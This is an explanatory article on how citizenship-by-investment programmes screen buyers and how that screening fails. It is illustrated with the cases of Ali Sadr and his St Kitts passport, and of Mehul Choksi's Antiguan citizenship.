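# Citizenship-by-investment programmes and failures to screen their buyers

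## How states sell citizenship and check the buyers

Under citizenship by investment, a state grants citizenship in return for a payment or investment and requires little or no residence. Five Caribbean states, Vanuatu and a few other countries run such programmes. People buy citizenship for reasons such as easier travel, a refuge from danger at home and a place to keep money abroad, and many of them earned that money lawfully. Others have bought a second nationality to hide who they are or to stay out of reach of the police. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, studied this abuse with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Their report, *Misuse of Citizenship and Residency by Investment Programmes* (2023), describes billions of dollars in fraud and money laundering through the programmes.

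### Citizenship, passports and residence

Citizenship is legal membership of a state. A passport is a document that a state issues, normally to its citizens, so that they can travel and prove who they are. A state can also issue a passport without granting citizenship. According to IMI Daily's *History of Citizenship by Investment*, a trade-press timeline, Tonga began in 1982 by selling passports that conferred no citizenship, and only an amendment of 1984 allowed its king to sell citizenship itself. Revocation, the withdrawal of citizenship already granted, does not by itself recover the person's passport. Chen, Hukka and colleagues reported in *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union Selected Issues* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that the Caribbean states selling citizenship were still working out in 2025 how to get cancelled passports back.

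Most foreigners who become citizens do so by ordinary naturalisation, applying after they have lived in the country for years. They often have to show that they speak the language or have put down roots. Some legal tests require a "genuine link" to the state, such as residence or family. Conventional immigration systems, as FATF/OECD point out, assess people on attributes that they cannot transfer to anyone else. Ten years of residence is one example. An investment programme assesses people on wealth, which they may have acquired legally or illegally, or received from a rich backer.

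Residence by investment, known as the "golden visa", sells a permit to live in a country but not an immediate passport. The buyer may have to rent or buy a home there, open a bank account and pay bills, and must usually renew the permit or apply for naturalisation later. Each of these steps gives officials another chance to check the buyer. A state that sells citizenship outright has to do nearly all its checking before granting it. Some customers buy citizenship first, then use the new passport to apply for a golden visa in the country where they want to live.

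### From St Kitts to a wider market

St Kitts and Nevis, then newly independent, opened the first modern programme in 1984, but it hardly mattered for twenty years. The country reportedly sold six passports in 2005, according to *Conflicts Of Interest And Controversial Clients* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. That same year, the government shut down the islands' unprofitable sugar industry, which had dominated the economy for centuries, as IFC Review's *Case Study* of the programme recounts.

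In 2006 the government hired Henley & Partners, a firm that advises wealthy clients on residence and citizenship. Its five-year contract entitled it to US$20,000 for every successful applicant. According to the firm, a redesign in 2006 and 2007 gave the programme a dedicated office, simpler procedures, new forms, international promotion and an option to make a cash contribution. These changes allowed the state to sell citizenship in volume.

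Several European Union countries set up or expanded programmes after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The FATF and OECD cite an estimate that more than 132,000 people obtained residence or citizenship in the EU through investment between 2011 and 2019. Chen and colleagues listed Turkey, Malta, Vanuatu, Nauru, Jordan, Egypt and Cambodia as notable active sellers of citizenship outside the Caribbean in April 2025. Hammett notes in *Sovereignty Sales, Economic Revitalisation and Inclusive Development in SIDS* that Vanuatu has two programmes, one of them only for Chinese investors.

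The table gives the main terms of the five Caribbean programmes. The dates, funds and holding periods come from Chen and colleagues, and the revenue shares come from the IMF's *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union 2026 Discussion on Common Policies of Member Countries* (2026). Sources differ on when the programmes began. *Citizenship by Investment*, by the Caribbean journalists' network CIJN, dates Dominica's programme to 1991 and St Lucia's to 2015.

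| State | Start | Cash option pays into | Minimum years an investor must hold property | Sales as share of government revenue excluding grants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 2013 | National Development Fund | 5 | 11.5% |
| Dominica | 1993 | Economic Diversification Fund | 3 | 59.0% |
| Grenada | 2013 | National Transformation Fund | 5 | 19.2% |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 1984 | Sustainable Island State Contribution | 7 | 18.1% |
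| St Lucia | 2016 | National Economic Fund | 5 | 3.3% |

All five Caribbean programmes have charged at least US$200,000 since the summer of 2024, when they introduced a common minimum price under outside pressure. St Kitts and Nevis doubled its fees in 2023 and has kept the highest prices in the region, according to the IMF's *St. Kitts and Nevis 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Processing times vary far more than prices. FATF/OECD found that some programmes worldwide had offered a decision within 48 hours, while others took months or years. They also found that criminals compared programmes to find the checks and prices that suited them.

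### One application from start to finish

A businessman who wants Caribbean citizenship for himself, his wife and their children goes through much the same steps in all five programmes, though their order differs a little.

A buyer may well deal first with a marketing agent. These agents recruit buyers in the countries where they live, often beyond the reach of any regulator in the selling state, and some advertise programmes they have no authority to represent. The application itself must go through an authorised agent, a licensed private firm that prepares and files the papers. This agent is supposed to check that the client is eligible and the documents are complete. Some authorised agents earn a commission on each successful application, and some must bring in a minimum number of applications each year to keep their licence. FATF/OECD note that these terms discourage agents from turning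 away doubtful clients, since doing so means giving up the commission and moving closer to losing the licence.

Banks handle applicants' payments and have their own legal duty to run know-your-customer checks, which cover the identity and risk of their clients. These checks should include the source of funds, meaning evidence of where the applicant's money came from. How well a bank does them depends on the local banking system and its supervisors. A bank that only runs the government's account may see the payment arrive without looking further into the payer. Even so, immigration officials sometimes assume that the bank has examined the money and don't investigate it further themselves.

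The file then reaches the citizenship unit, the government office that receives applications and recommends approval or refusal. The unit or the immigration department checks the applicant's identity documents, immigration history, criminal record and evidence about the money. All five Caribbean programmes now also interview every applicant. The unit typically also supervises the agents, appoints the vetting firms and promotes the programme to customers, so the people who judge the buyers may also have to find them. In some countries the unit is a quasi-commercial body under a chief executive.

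The unit uses a private vetting firm, usually foreign, for due diligence, the deeper checks on an applicant's identity, criminal record, sanctions status, reputation and money. The firm searches the press and company registers in many languages, interviews people, and tries to verify the applicant's assets and how he acquired them. In programmes that sell citizenship, the government normally commissions the report when the application arrives, and Dominica includes the cost of due diligence in its own budget for goods and services. Some residence programmes have instead let applicants order the report themselves, which allowed them to commission several and submit the most favourable, or to alter the one they had.

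Vetting firms have no access to police files, intelligence or the suspicious-transaction reports that banks send to the authorities. They report their findings without taking a position on the outcome, and the government decides what to make of those findings.

Public bodies check some of the information that the firms cannot see. The Joint Regional Communications Centre, part of the Caribbean Community's crime and security agency, runs the applicant's name through international databases such as Interpol's. It lets small states pool resources that none of them could easily afford alone. Each country's financial intelligence unit, the office that collects suspicious-transaction reports, also screens the name. A name search can only find what somebody has entered, so if the businessman has never come to the attention of a participating country, the regional check will probably find nothing,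 whatever he has done elsewhere.

The government then decides on the application. Some programmes elsewhere have offered a decision within 48 hours, which leaves hardly any time to trace money through several countries or get a reply from a foreign police force.

Programmes differ over when the buyer pays. Buyers who choose the cash option pay into a government fund. Those who choose property typically buy a share in a new hotel, often through an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until the developer meets agreed conditions. They must then keep the share for the period shown in the table. After that, some programmes allow another applicant to invest in the same share.

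New citizens gain the right to a passport. Most programmes worldwide do not require them to live in the country or even visit it, though this is changing in the Caribbean. St Kitts and Nevis has announced residence and physical-presence requirements, and Dominica has passed a law that introduces a residence rule and is working on biometric screening of applicants, according to the IMF's *Dominica 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Much of what buyers pay for is access to other countries. Visa waivers let them make short visits without a visa, and a second nationality can help them open bank accounts and form companies abroad. It may also make them harder to identify. Some programmes have let applicants change their names during the process, and one country that FATF/OECD consulted outlawed the practice in 2014.

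After granting citizenship, states mostly stop checking the buyer. The law usually lets them revoke citizenship if the buyer lied, never really made the investment, committed crimes or threatened national security. But citizens have no permit to renew, so nothing prompts the citizenship unit to look at them again. A few vetting firms offer continued monitoring, which in practice means automated searches of the press, sanctions lists and court records.

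### Why the seller has a reason to approve

Dominica earned US$229.7 million from selling citizenship in 2025, which the IMF puts at 30.9 per cent of the country's GDP. The money pays for much of Dominica's public investment. The largest current project is a new international airport, and if sales drop unexpectedly, the government plans to direct the remaining money towards finishing it.

At that level of dependence, refusing more applicants is expensive. By a rough calculation, Dominica would have lost about US$11.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of GDP, in 2025 if it had turned away one more paying applicant in every twenty and nobody had taken their places. The IMF calculates that Dominica already needs at least EC$25 million (about US$9.3 million) in extra savings or taxes in the 2026/27 fiscal year to comply with its own budget rule. Losing another US$11.5 million would more than double that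 amount. This can influence officials' decisions even if nobody takes a bribe. A refusal loses all the revenue at once, while the harm from a bad approval may come years later or never, and part of it falls on other countries.

In 2022, St Kitts and Nevis earned 25.8 per cent of GDP from citizenship sales, more than half of all government revenue. In 2023 it tightened its checks ahead of its neighbours, barred applicants from certain countries and doubled its fees. Revenue from sales fell to 8.6 per cent of GDP in 2024 and 5.3 per cent in 2025, and a small budget surplus in 2023 became a deficit of 11.7 per cent of GDP in 2025. The IMF thinks the reforms "likely contributed" to the fall, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the higher price from that of the stricter checks, because both were introduced together. Dominica's sales held at around 34 per cent of GDP through 2023 and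 2024, which is consistent with buyers moving to a cheaper or easier seller but does not prove that they did. In *Diversification Fueling Economic Growth in Saint Kitts and Nevis* (2026), a statement from its information service, SKNIS, the St Kitts government presents its lower reliance on what it calls a "vulnerable" programme as an achievement.

Chen and colleagues estimate that payments and investments under the five programmes in 2023 may have totalled about a fifth of the currency union's GDP, far more than governments recorded as revenue. Most of the rest went into property projects, so hotel developers also have a financial interest in a steady flow of approvals.

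Governments also have reasons to refuse applicants. After a scandal, a country can lose its visa waivers, which are a large part of what it sells and which its native citizens also use. Foreign banks can also close the accounts through which the islands' own banks make international payments. A government that expects to sell citizenship for decades ought to care about both risks. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether these risks outweigh the need for revenue. Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada and St Lucia periodically publish figures on applications, but Dominica and St Kitts and Nevis, the two oldest programmes, publish only what appears in their fiscal accounts. Nobody without access to their files can test whether refusals fall when the government is short of money. Dependence on sales gives officials a motive for leniency, but individual cases are needed to show whether they acted on it.

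### Four kinds of failure

FATF/OECD gathered questionnaires from 36 jurisdictions and consulted officials, firms and academics. This material helps show how checks go wrong but is poor evidence of how often they do. Kristin Surak, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, calls the resulting report the most thorough on the subject so far, but notes that empirical work remains limited (Surak 2024, in *The Misuse of Citizenship and Residence by Investment*). The weaknesses that FATF/OECD describe fall into four kinds, each of which needs a different remedy.

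Sometimes nobody looked for the damaging fact. The agent left checks on the money to the bank, and officials assumed the bank had done them. In other cases, the checks covered the wrong person. High-risk people commonly give money to a husband or wife, who files as the main applicant, and then join the application as a dependant, hoping for easier approval. Portugal noticed this in its residence programme among the families of politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions. Avoiding these failures required someone to ask about everyone whose money or name was involved, rather than more skill at searching.

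In other cases, screeners checked the buyer but missed the problem. Cyprus reported that a man who was already a fugitive in a fraud case obtained a false identity from another country, including a passport and birth certificate, and used it to acquire Cypriot citizenship, which Cyprus later revoked. A search under the false name was unlikely to find him, but a fingerprint comparison might have. Searches can also miss a buyer whose real name is spelled differently on two genuine documents. Fixing these failures requires better screening methods and wider access to records.

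A government can also grant citizenship after the vetting firm or the police have reported damaging information about an applicant, because the firms give no verdict and the state makes the decision. An official may have taken a bribe, or ministers may have wanted the revenue, but they may also have judged in good faith that an allegation was too weak to act on, so an overruled warning does not prove corruption. To confirm that a warning was overruled, outsiders need both the vetting report and the record of the decision, which they will seldom see together without an inquiry or a leak.

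The last kind concerns facts that arose, or became known, only after the grant. Some people buy citizenship as insurance before they commit a crime or before anyone discovers it. In another case from Cyprus, a man became a citizen under his real name, then changed it by sworn affidavit and used his new Cypriot papers to open bank accounts, register companies and buy property. A search on the day of the grant could not have found the new name because he had not yet adopted it. States can deal with such facts only if they keep monitoring the people who bought citizenship and can revoke it.

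A fact about a buyer counts as missed if a police force, court, regulator or newspaper anywhere had it on record when the government made its decision, and as late if nobody did. One buyer can get through for more than one of these reasons, and a government embarrassed by a sale has an incentive to describe a missed fact as a late one.

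## Iranian buyers in St Kitts and Nevis

On 20 May 2014 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned American banks about the St Kitts programme. In its advisory, *Abuse of the Citizenship-by-Investment Program* (FIN-2014-A004), FinCEN wrote that some foreigners were becoming citizens to "mask their identity and geographic background" and so evade sanctions or commit other financial crimes. FinCEN thought lax controls made the programme attractive to them. Citizenship at the time cost either a US$250,000 contribution to the country's Sugar Industry Diversification Foundation or at least US$400,000 in approved property.

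The advisory gave one example. FinCEN believed that several Iranians on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had obtained St Kitts passports through the programme. The advisory did not name them or say when they became citizens and when OFAC listed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether St Kitts missed the listings or approved these buyers before OFAC listed them. The advisory is good evidence of what American officials feared, but it does little to show where the St Kitts checks went wrong.

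The St Kitts government announced in 2013 that it was suspending all Iranians from the programme. FinCEN believed that Iranians were still getting passports through it in 2014, but gave no figures and did not explain how. Officials may have ignored the ban or still been processing applications filed before it, and Iranians with a second nationality could have applied as citizens of the other country. Even a strictly enforced ban does not affect people who bought citizenship earlier, and it shuts out Iranians with good reason to want a refuge.

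### What a passport can leave out

A passport normally gives the holder's place of birth. Suppose a man born in Tehran opens a bank account with a St Kitts passport and an address in Dubai. The clerk would have an obvious reason to ask about Iran if the passport gave his birthplace, but without it nothing in the file would connect him to Iran.

The omission also weakens sanctions screening. Screening software compares the customer's name with those on the list and often finds several similar names, especially when the names come from another alphabet. Staff then rule out false matches by comparing dates of birth, birthplaces and nationalities. A sanctioned Iranian with a Caribbean nationality and no recorded birthplace matches the list entry on fewer of these details, so staff may dismiss a true match.

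A change of name can stop the software from finding any match. The bank then needs another document to connect the two names, unless the passport records the former name or OFAC has learned of the new one.

FinCEN suggested that banks ask for a government-issued document other than the St Kitts passport, or in addition to it, or that they establish the customer's identity by means other than documents, so that they could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was and which country he came from. If a bank filed a suspicious-activity report on someone who had used a purchased passport, FinCEN asked it to write "SKN Passport" in the report, which would let investigators find all such reports with one search. FinCEN also reminded banks of their duties under OFAC's sanctions if they believed that a customer was on OFAC's list.

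Banks could follow this advice only if they knew who had bought their passports. Native citizens carry St Kitts passports too, and FinCEN did not tell banks how to distinguish the two groups. FinCEN said it did not mean to disturb normal relations between American banks and the country, but the simplest course for a cautious bank was to question everyone who presented a St Kitts passport.

### Canada's visa and the passport recall

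Canada went further six months later by requiring visas from all citizens of St Kitts and Nevis from 22 November 2014. They had not needed one since independence in 1983. Canada's notice, *St. Kitts and Nevis citizens now need a visa* (2014), cited the programme's "identity management practices" and the need to determine the "true identity" of passport holders.

Officials set out their reasoning more fully in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations* (2014). They had unpublished evidence that people from other countries were using St Kitts passports to avoid the security screening in Canada's visa process. Canada normally checked visa-exempt travellers against databases during the journey or on arrival. The border officer then had to decide using whatever papers the traveller was carrying, usually only the passport. A visa officer has more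 time and can ask for a birth certificate before deciding.

A birth certificate shows a person's birthplace and original name, so the visa requirement let Canada recover facts that a passport might omit. Neither the Canadian officials nor FinCEN mentioned missing birthplaces or changed names in their published reasons. But both were worried about passports that concealed who the holder was or where he came from, as a missing birthplace or changed name would have done.

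Canadian officials acknowledged that St Kitts was already reforming its programme. They still imposed the visa requirement because earlier buyers held passports valid for up to ten years. The requirement applied to both old and new buyers, but also to everyone born on the islands.

Canada expected to lose little by requiring visas, since only about 800 people a year visited from St Kitts and Nevis. It offered legitimate travellers visas lasting up to ten years. The St Kitts government told citizens in a national address that they could apply online without travelling to Trinidad, and that people from some 147 countries already needed a Canadian visa (Nevis Pages, 2014). In the same regulation, Canada dropped its visa requirement for Chileans, partly because it trusted Chile's border controls and identity management.

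The affair also revealed that St Kitts had appointed an Iranian national as its special envoy to Turkey and Azerbaijan. Patrice Nisbett, the minister of immigration and foreign affairs, confirmed the appointment, as RTC 89 FM (2014) reported. It was a political decision and does not show that the citizenship unit had failed to screen him. The Canadian officials did not mention the appointment in their reasons for the regulation.

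After Canada's decision, the St Kitts government announced that it would recall a number of passports (Jessop, 2014, *Is it time to review those Caribbean citizenship programs*). A recall lets a government replace passports with ones that carry fuller details, but the holder stays a citizen. It works only if the holder returns the passport or border officers learn that it is no longer valid, and someone who bought a passport to hide his origins has less reason than other holders to return it.

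FinCEN kept its advisory in place for almost twelve years. By August 2016 the St Kitts government was trying to get it lifted, and the foreign minister, Mark Brantley, said the country had made drastic changes to the programme (SKNIS, 2016). FinCEN rescinded the advisory on 24 February 2026, explaining that the passports linked to the people it had been worried about had expired, according to *FinCEN rescinds advisory on St. Kitts and Nevis* (2026), a notice from the ICBA, an American bankers' association. Banks no longer had to label their reports, according to the text of the announcement on the blog nims360 (2026).

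In SKNIS's *FinCEN Rescinds 2014 Advisory* (2026), the St Kitts government called FinCEN's decision a milestone in three years of reform. FinCEN gave a narrower reason, which was that the passports had expired. The reforms may have helped persuade it, but the passports would have expired without them. A citizen whose passport expires can also apply for a new one, unless the state has revoked his citizenship. FinCEN never named the people concerned, so outsiders cannot check what became of their citizenship.

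### Ali Sadr's passport

The best-documented Iranian buyer is Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad, whom the American courts call Sadr. He came from a wealthy business family and moved to the United States in 2000. He applied for asylum there in 2003, saying the Iranian authorities had tortured him, and received it in 2004. He bought St Kitts citizenship in 2009 for US$250,000, according to a prosecution filing that MaltaToday describes in *The Hasheminejad enigma*.

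Sadr testified at his trial in 2020 that he bought St Kitts citizenship because he needed "a Plan B" after losing his asylum and his permission to work when his lawyer came under investigation. He called the programme "a fast-track option", as MaltaToday reported in *Pilatus owner tells court he needed ‘Plan B’ when US revoked asylum*. Prosecutors, however, placed the loss of asylum in 2010, a year after the purchase, though he may have expected it. They also disputed that he feared going back to Iran, saying he had travelled there more than 20 times between 2010 and 2015. Still, expecting to lose asylum would be a lawful reason to buy a second nationality.

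No public evidence suggests that St Kitts overlooked anything about him in 2009. The ban on Iranians came four years later, and the American charges came nine years later. His lawyers, Heberlig and Weingarten, wrote that neither he, his father nor any of the companies involved in his case was on OFAC's list of sanctioned persons. He therefore differed from the listed Iranian buyers in FinCEN's advisory.

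After the purchase, Sadr did business as a citizen of St Kitts. The commercial register of the Swiss canton of Zug listed him in connection with three companies, each time as a St Kitts citizen living in Dubai, according to *Swiss media reports on connections with Ali Sadr* (2018). One of the companies dated from March 2010. These entries do not depend on the American prosecution. They show which nationality he presented but not why, and a citizen of St Kitts is entitled to register as one.

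When the FBI arrested Sadr in March 2018, prosecutors accused him of scheming to evade US economic sanctions. According to their account, which Iran Watch reproduced in *Iranian National Arrested for Scheme to Evade U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2018), an Iranian company belonging to Sadr's family had a contract worth about US$476 million to build some 7,000 homes in Venezuela. In 2010, they alleged, Sadr and another man used St Kitts passports and an address in the United Arab Emirates to set up two companies, Clarity in Switzerland and Stratus Turkey in Turkey. Sadr then opened dollar accounts for both at a Swiss bank. Between April 2011 and November 2013, the Venezuelan client paid some US$115 million into those accounts in about 15 payments.

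The money went from Venezuela's foreign bank accounts to Switzerland, but it passed through banks in the United States because the payments were in dollars. Prosecutors argued that by processing the payments, the American banks had indirectly provided a financial service to a company in Iran, which the sanctions forbid. The defence replied that the money had never gone to or through Iran and that the family had earned it by building houses.

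On the prosecution's theory, Sadr's absence from OFAC's list did not matter. The sanctions covered services to Iran generally, so a bank had to work out that Iranians were behind the two companies, and it could not establish that by searching for listed names. A St Kitts passport and a Dubai address would have removed two of the clearest clues from the paperwork. A purchased nationality could plausibly help someone evade sanctions on a whole country in this way, whatever Sadr intended.

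The passport would have been only one part of the concealment that prosecutors described. In *Iranian National Convicted For Scheme To Evade U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2020), a statement issued after the trial, they accused Sadr of shortening the Iranian company's name to its initials, having staff take down websites, lying to banks about who owned the companies, and altering or backdating documents. They also said one of the offshore companies was in St Kitts, though in 2018 they had said it was in the British Virgin Islands. A person can register a company in either place without being a citizen.

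Even with those precautions, some banks became suspicious. In June 2011 Commerzbank reported a payment to OFAC because Stratus "may be an Iranian Company", and J.P. Morgan rejected a transfer from Stratus Turkey that it thought involved an Iranian institution. The defence described both incidents in its request for an acquittal, according to MaltaToday. The family's Iranian group also used the name Stratus, which gave Commerzbank a clue to the Iranian connection whatever passport the owner held. An OFAC enforcement officer testified that he knew of no agency investigation into the payments.

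The passport also could not have hidden Sadr's origins from American immigration officials, who had held his asylum file since 2003. He testified that he received a US green card in November 2012. If his new nationality misled anyone, it was more likely a bank or company registrar without access to the asylum file.

Prosecutors opposed bail in 2018, arguing in part that the defendant might flee because he appeared to hold four unexpired St Kitts passports and an unexpired Iranian one, and used them interchangeably when travelling. A traveller with several passports can spread his stamps among them, so an officer who sees one gets only part of his travel history. The claim about his passports is the prosecutors' argument, not a finding by the court.

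### The conviction that did not stand

On 16 March 2020 a jury convicted Sadr of five offences, including conspiracy to evade the sanctions, bank fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him of a sixth, conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors and agents had failed to give the defence evidence that could have helped it, and on 5 June the U.S. government (2020) asked the court for permission to drop the case against Sadr and his co-defendant, Bahram Karimi. The court set the verdict aside four months after the conviction.

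Judge Alison Nathan set the verdict aside on 17 July and ordered that it "has no legal effect", as Michigan Public (2020) reported. She dismissed the charges against Sadr with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring them again. When she pressed the government for an explanation, it revealed still more errors, according to CaseBriefsCo's summary of *United States v. Nejad*. In a later opinion, *United States v. Nejad* (2021), she criticised prosecutors for misusing material obtained with search warrants.

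A jury convicted Sadr of money laundering, but the judge annulled the conviction because of how the government had run the case, without ruling on whether its allegations were true. He legally has no conviction, and no criminal court in the United States will now decide those charges. Some later reports misstate this outcome. BusinessNow.mt, for example, wrote that the court had found him not guilty of money laundering.

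His testimony and the Zug register show that he bought the citizenship and presented himself as a citizen of St Kitts. The claim that he used the passport to hide Iranian ownership from banks is still an allegation.

### Pilatus Bank

Sadr also owned Pilatus Bank in Malta, a member of the European Union. The bank applied for its licence in late 2013 and received it in January 2014, according to *Points to be made (1)* (2017), a post on the website of the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. The post complained that the regulator had let an Iranian with a St Kitts passport set up a bank when a Maltese bank would refuse to open an account for one. André Camilleri, the regulator's director-general at the time, told a court that there had been no reason to refuse the licence, according to FinTelegram's *Malta’s MFSA saw no reason why to deny a license*.

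The regulator granted the licence four months before FinCEN's advisory, so it cannot have ignored that warning. Neither the complaint nor Camilleri's answer shows that the passport helped Sadr get the licence. Finding out would require knowing which nationalities he declared to the regulator and how closely it examined his money. American prosecutors later alleged that he had paid US$500,000 into Pilatus from a company account in the United Arab Emirates that he had not disclosed to the US Treasury, but their case collapsed, so that is unproven too.

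The bank lost its licence because of the arrest. Customers asked to withdraw €51.4 million, about 40 per cent of its deposits. Its main borrower ended a contract early, and the bank lost the correspondent bank that handled its international payments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the litigation, *EU General Court holds that indictment of a controlling shareholder may justify* (2022). In June 2018 the MFSA (2018), Malta's financial regulator, recommended withdrawing the licence, citing the charges against the owner and the bank's liquidity. The European Central Bank withdrew it that November.

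The ECB reasoned that Sadr, the bank's only shareholder, no longer met the requirement that a bank's owners be of good repute. His St Kitts citizenship is not among the grounds that A&O Shearman reports, and *The long arm of sanctions indictments*, by another law firm, Linklaters, does not mention it. The decision is therefore not evidence that European supervisors closed the bank over a purchased passport. Nor is it evidence that they considered such a passport harmless, since the arrest was sufficient reason to act.

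Pilatus challenged the ECB's withdrawal of its licence before the EU's General Court, pointing out that the American charges no longer stood. The court refused to consider this because it judges a decision on the facts at the time it was made (Malta Business Weekly, *EU Court rejects Pilatus Bank’s challenge to ECB licence withdrawal*). In 2022 it ruled for the ECB. It held that an indictment alone does not destroy an owner's good repute, but that evidence of the public's reaction to it can justify withdrawing a licence.

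The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled that ruling in February 2024. It found that the General Court should have checked whether the bank's lawyer had proper authority to act for it. He did not, so the Court of Justice held the bank's action inadmissible, according to MaltaToday's *EU Court definitively rejects Pilatus challenge of ECB decisions withdrawing licence* and the official title of *Case C-256/22 P* (2024). The bank's licence remains withdrawn, although the charges that led to the withdrawal no longer stand.

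## Mehul Choksi and Antigua and Barbuda

Mehul Choksi, an Indian jeweller, became a citizen of Antigua and Barbuda in November 2017, less than three months before India opened a criminal case against him over one of its largest alleged bank frauds. He denies the charges, and no court has convicted him of them. He has resisted returning to India ever since, first in Antigua and later in Belgium.

Choksi owned the Gitanjali Group, a jewellery business with about 4,000 shops in India. In 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned lender, announced that it had discovered an alleged US$1.8 billion fraud at a single branch in Mumbai (Kalra and Mehta, *Indian jeweller Choksi accused in nearly $2 billion bank fraud case arrested in Belgium*). Investigators accuse Choksi and his nephew Nirav Modi, also a jeweller, of running the fraud with help from bank staff.

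The alleged scheme relied on letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay a loan its customer takes from another bank. The International Chamber of Commerce describes allegations that employees of Punjab National Bank issued the letters without proper security and sent them through the SWIFT messaging network, but kept them out of the bank's main software. Overseas branches of Indian banks then lent money against the letters, and much of it allegedly went to shell companies that the two men controlled.

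### From application to flight

Choksi asked the Mumbai police for a clearance certificate on 23 February 2017, and on 10 March his local police station reported that he had no criminal record, according to The Hindu. Antigua's citizenship unit received his application in May. The programme required an investment of US$200,000 at the time. It gave him a five-year passport with visa-free travel to 132 countries, according to The Wire's *Police Clearance Certificate From Indian MEA Facilitated Choksi’s Citizenship, Antigua Claims*.

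Some reports give 4 January 2018 as the date Choksi left India, others give 7 January, and NDTV gives 15 January. The last date is hard to believe, because he swore his oath of allegiance in Antigua that day, according to a citizenship unit press release quoted in IMI Daily's *Due Diligence Blunder?*. India's federal investigative agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), filed its case on 29 January.

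If the allegations are true, Choksi knew when he applied that the bank might discover the fraud, and he bought citizenship as insurance. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. His lawyer told an Indian court in 2019 that he had gone abroad for medical treatment and not to avoid prosecution.

### What India told Antigua

In August 2018, while India was seeking Choksi's return, Antigua's citizenship unit said the regional passport office in Mumbai, part of India's foreign ministry, had certified that it had "no adverse information" that would make him ineligible for travel facilities, including a visa for Antigua. The Quint reports that Antigua also cited third-party verification, an internet search and a search of World-Check, a commercial database of high-risk people. The unit had also said that Interpol and the Caribbean Community's security agency took part in the vetting.

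The Mumbai police confirmed that they had issued the clearance and defended it by saying that Choksi faced no criminal cases when he asked for it. The two sides agreed on the facts here but disagreed over who was to blame.

Antigua's claim about India's stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), is harder to check. Firstpost reported that the citizenship unit said it had found two SEBI investigations into Choksi, and that SEBI said both were closed. The unit therefore knew of something unfavourable when it approved him. This seems to conflict with its statement that the vetting had revealed "no derogatory information", unless it thought a closed investigation did not count.

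The police clearance was also weaker evidence than Antigua suggested. It covered only criminal cases, so it could not establish where Choksi's money came from or whether his companies were honestly run. It was eight months old when Antigua granted him citizenship, but a new certificate in November would probably have been clean too, because India's Central Bureau of Investigation did not file its case until the end of January.

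On this evidence, the alleged bank fraud became known only after Antigua granted Choksi citizenship, so its screeners did not miss it. No police force, court or regulator is known to have had it on record in November 2017. If the bank's staff did keep the letters out of its main software, a foreign vetting firm had little chance of finding them. IMI Daily similarly argued in *A Brief Summary of the Choksi Saga So Far and Its Implications for CBI* that it would be unfair to reproach the citizenship unit for approving a man who was not under criminal investigation. IMI Daily is a trade publication for the industry, but the dates support its argument.

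The SEBI investigations may not show that the unit's screening failed. If SEBI had closed them for lack of evidence, the unit could reasonably have discounted them. But if they were still open, or had ended in a penalty or settlement, Antigua approved Choksi despite a warning. Settling this would require SEBI's files and the unit's record of its decision.

### Why Antigua struggled to take the citizenship back

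India asked Antigua to extradite Choksi in August 2018. The countries had no extradition treaty, so India relied on reciprocity, a promise to treat Antigua's requests the same way, and on dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. By June 2019 Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, was calling Choksi a "crook" who had tarnished the programme's image, and promised to revoke his citizenship. The programme's reputation also mattered to native Antiguans, whose entry the United States has since restricted. In August 2019 the ICC reported that revocation and a return to India looked likely.

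Neither had happened by early 2021. Two unnamed Indian investigators told the Hindustan Times that Antigua had cancelled Choksi's citizenship in 2020 and that he was contesting the decision in a civil court. Antigua News Room reprinted the story as *Antigua revokes citizenship of Mehul Choksi* (2021), but the revocation may not have taken effect while it was under challenge. The High Court of Antigua and Barbuda later ruled that the government could not forcibly remove him, as IMI Daily reported in *Antigua High Court Rules Choksi Allowed to Remain Despite Govt’s Wish to Deport Him*. In late 2025 The Wire still described him as a citizen of Antigua and Barbuda.

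Browne's low opinion of Choksi was not a legal ground for revoking his citizenship, and India had accused him but not convicted him. An Antiguan minister said in June 2021 that the government had moved to rescind the citizenship because of a false declaration. To prove that, the government would have to identify a statement Choksi had made and show that it was untrue. If the form asked whether he faced criminal charges, "no" was apparently a true answer in May 2017. A question about regulators' investigations would have been riskier for him, but the citizenship unit said it already knew about those.

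Antigua's defence of its vetting made it harder to revoke Choksi's citizenship. The government had insisted that India had cleared him and that nobody had anything against him, which weakened any complaint that he had concealed his record. It could still argue that he had hidden the fraud itself, but then an Antiguan court might have to examine allegations that no Indian court had yet tried.

Citizenship also gained Choksi time, because he could contest its revocation first and his extradition afterwards. A government can normally deport a foreigner whose permit it has withdrawn, but a citizen has a right to live in the country, so Antigua had to settle his status first. The Indian investigators expected extradition proceedings to begin only once he had exhausted his appeal against revocation. Some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens at all, but Antigua did not take that position,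 and Browne had assured India that he would send Choksi back.

It is hard to say how much of the delay came from Choksi's citizenship. He could afford good lawyers, and a rich foreigner can also spend years fighting extradition. A British court ordered the extradition of his nephew, Modi, in February 2021, when Antigua had not yet settled whether Choksi was its citizen. This comparison is rough and can't isolate the effect of the passport, because Britain and Antigua have different courts and different legal arrangements with India.

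### The removal to Dominica

Choksi disappeared from Antigua in late May 2021 and turned up in Dominica, where the police arrested him for illegal entry. Indian agencies said he had been trying to escape to Cuba. His lawyers said that people working for India had kidnapped him and taken him to Dominica. India denies this.

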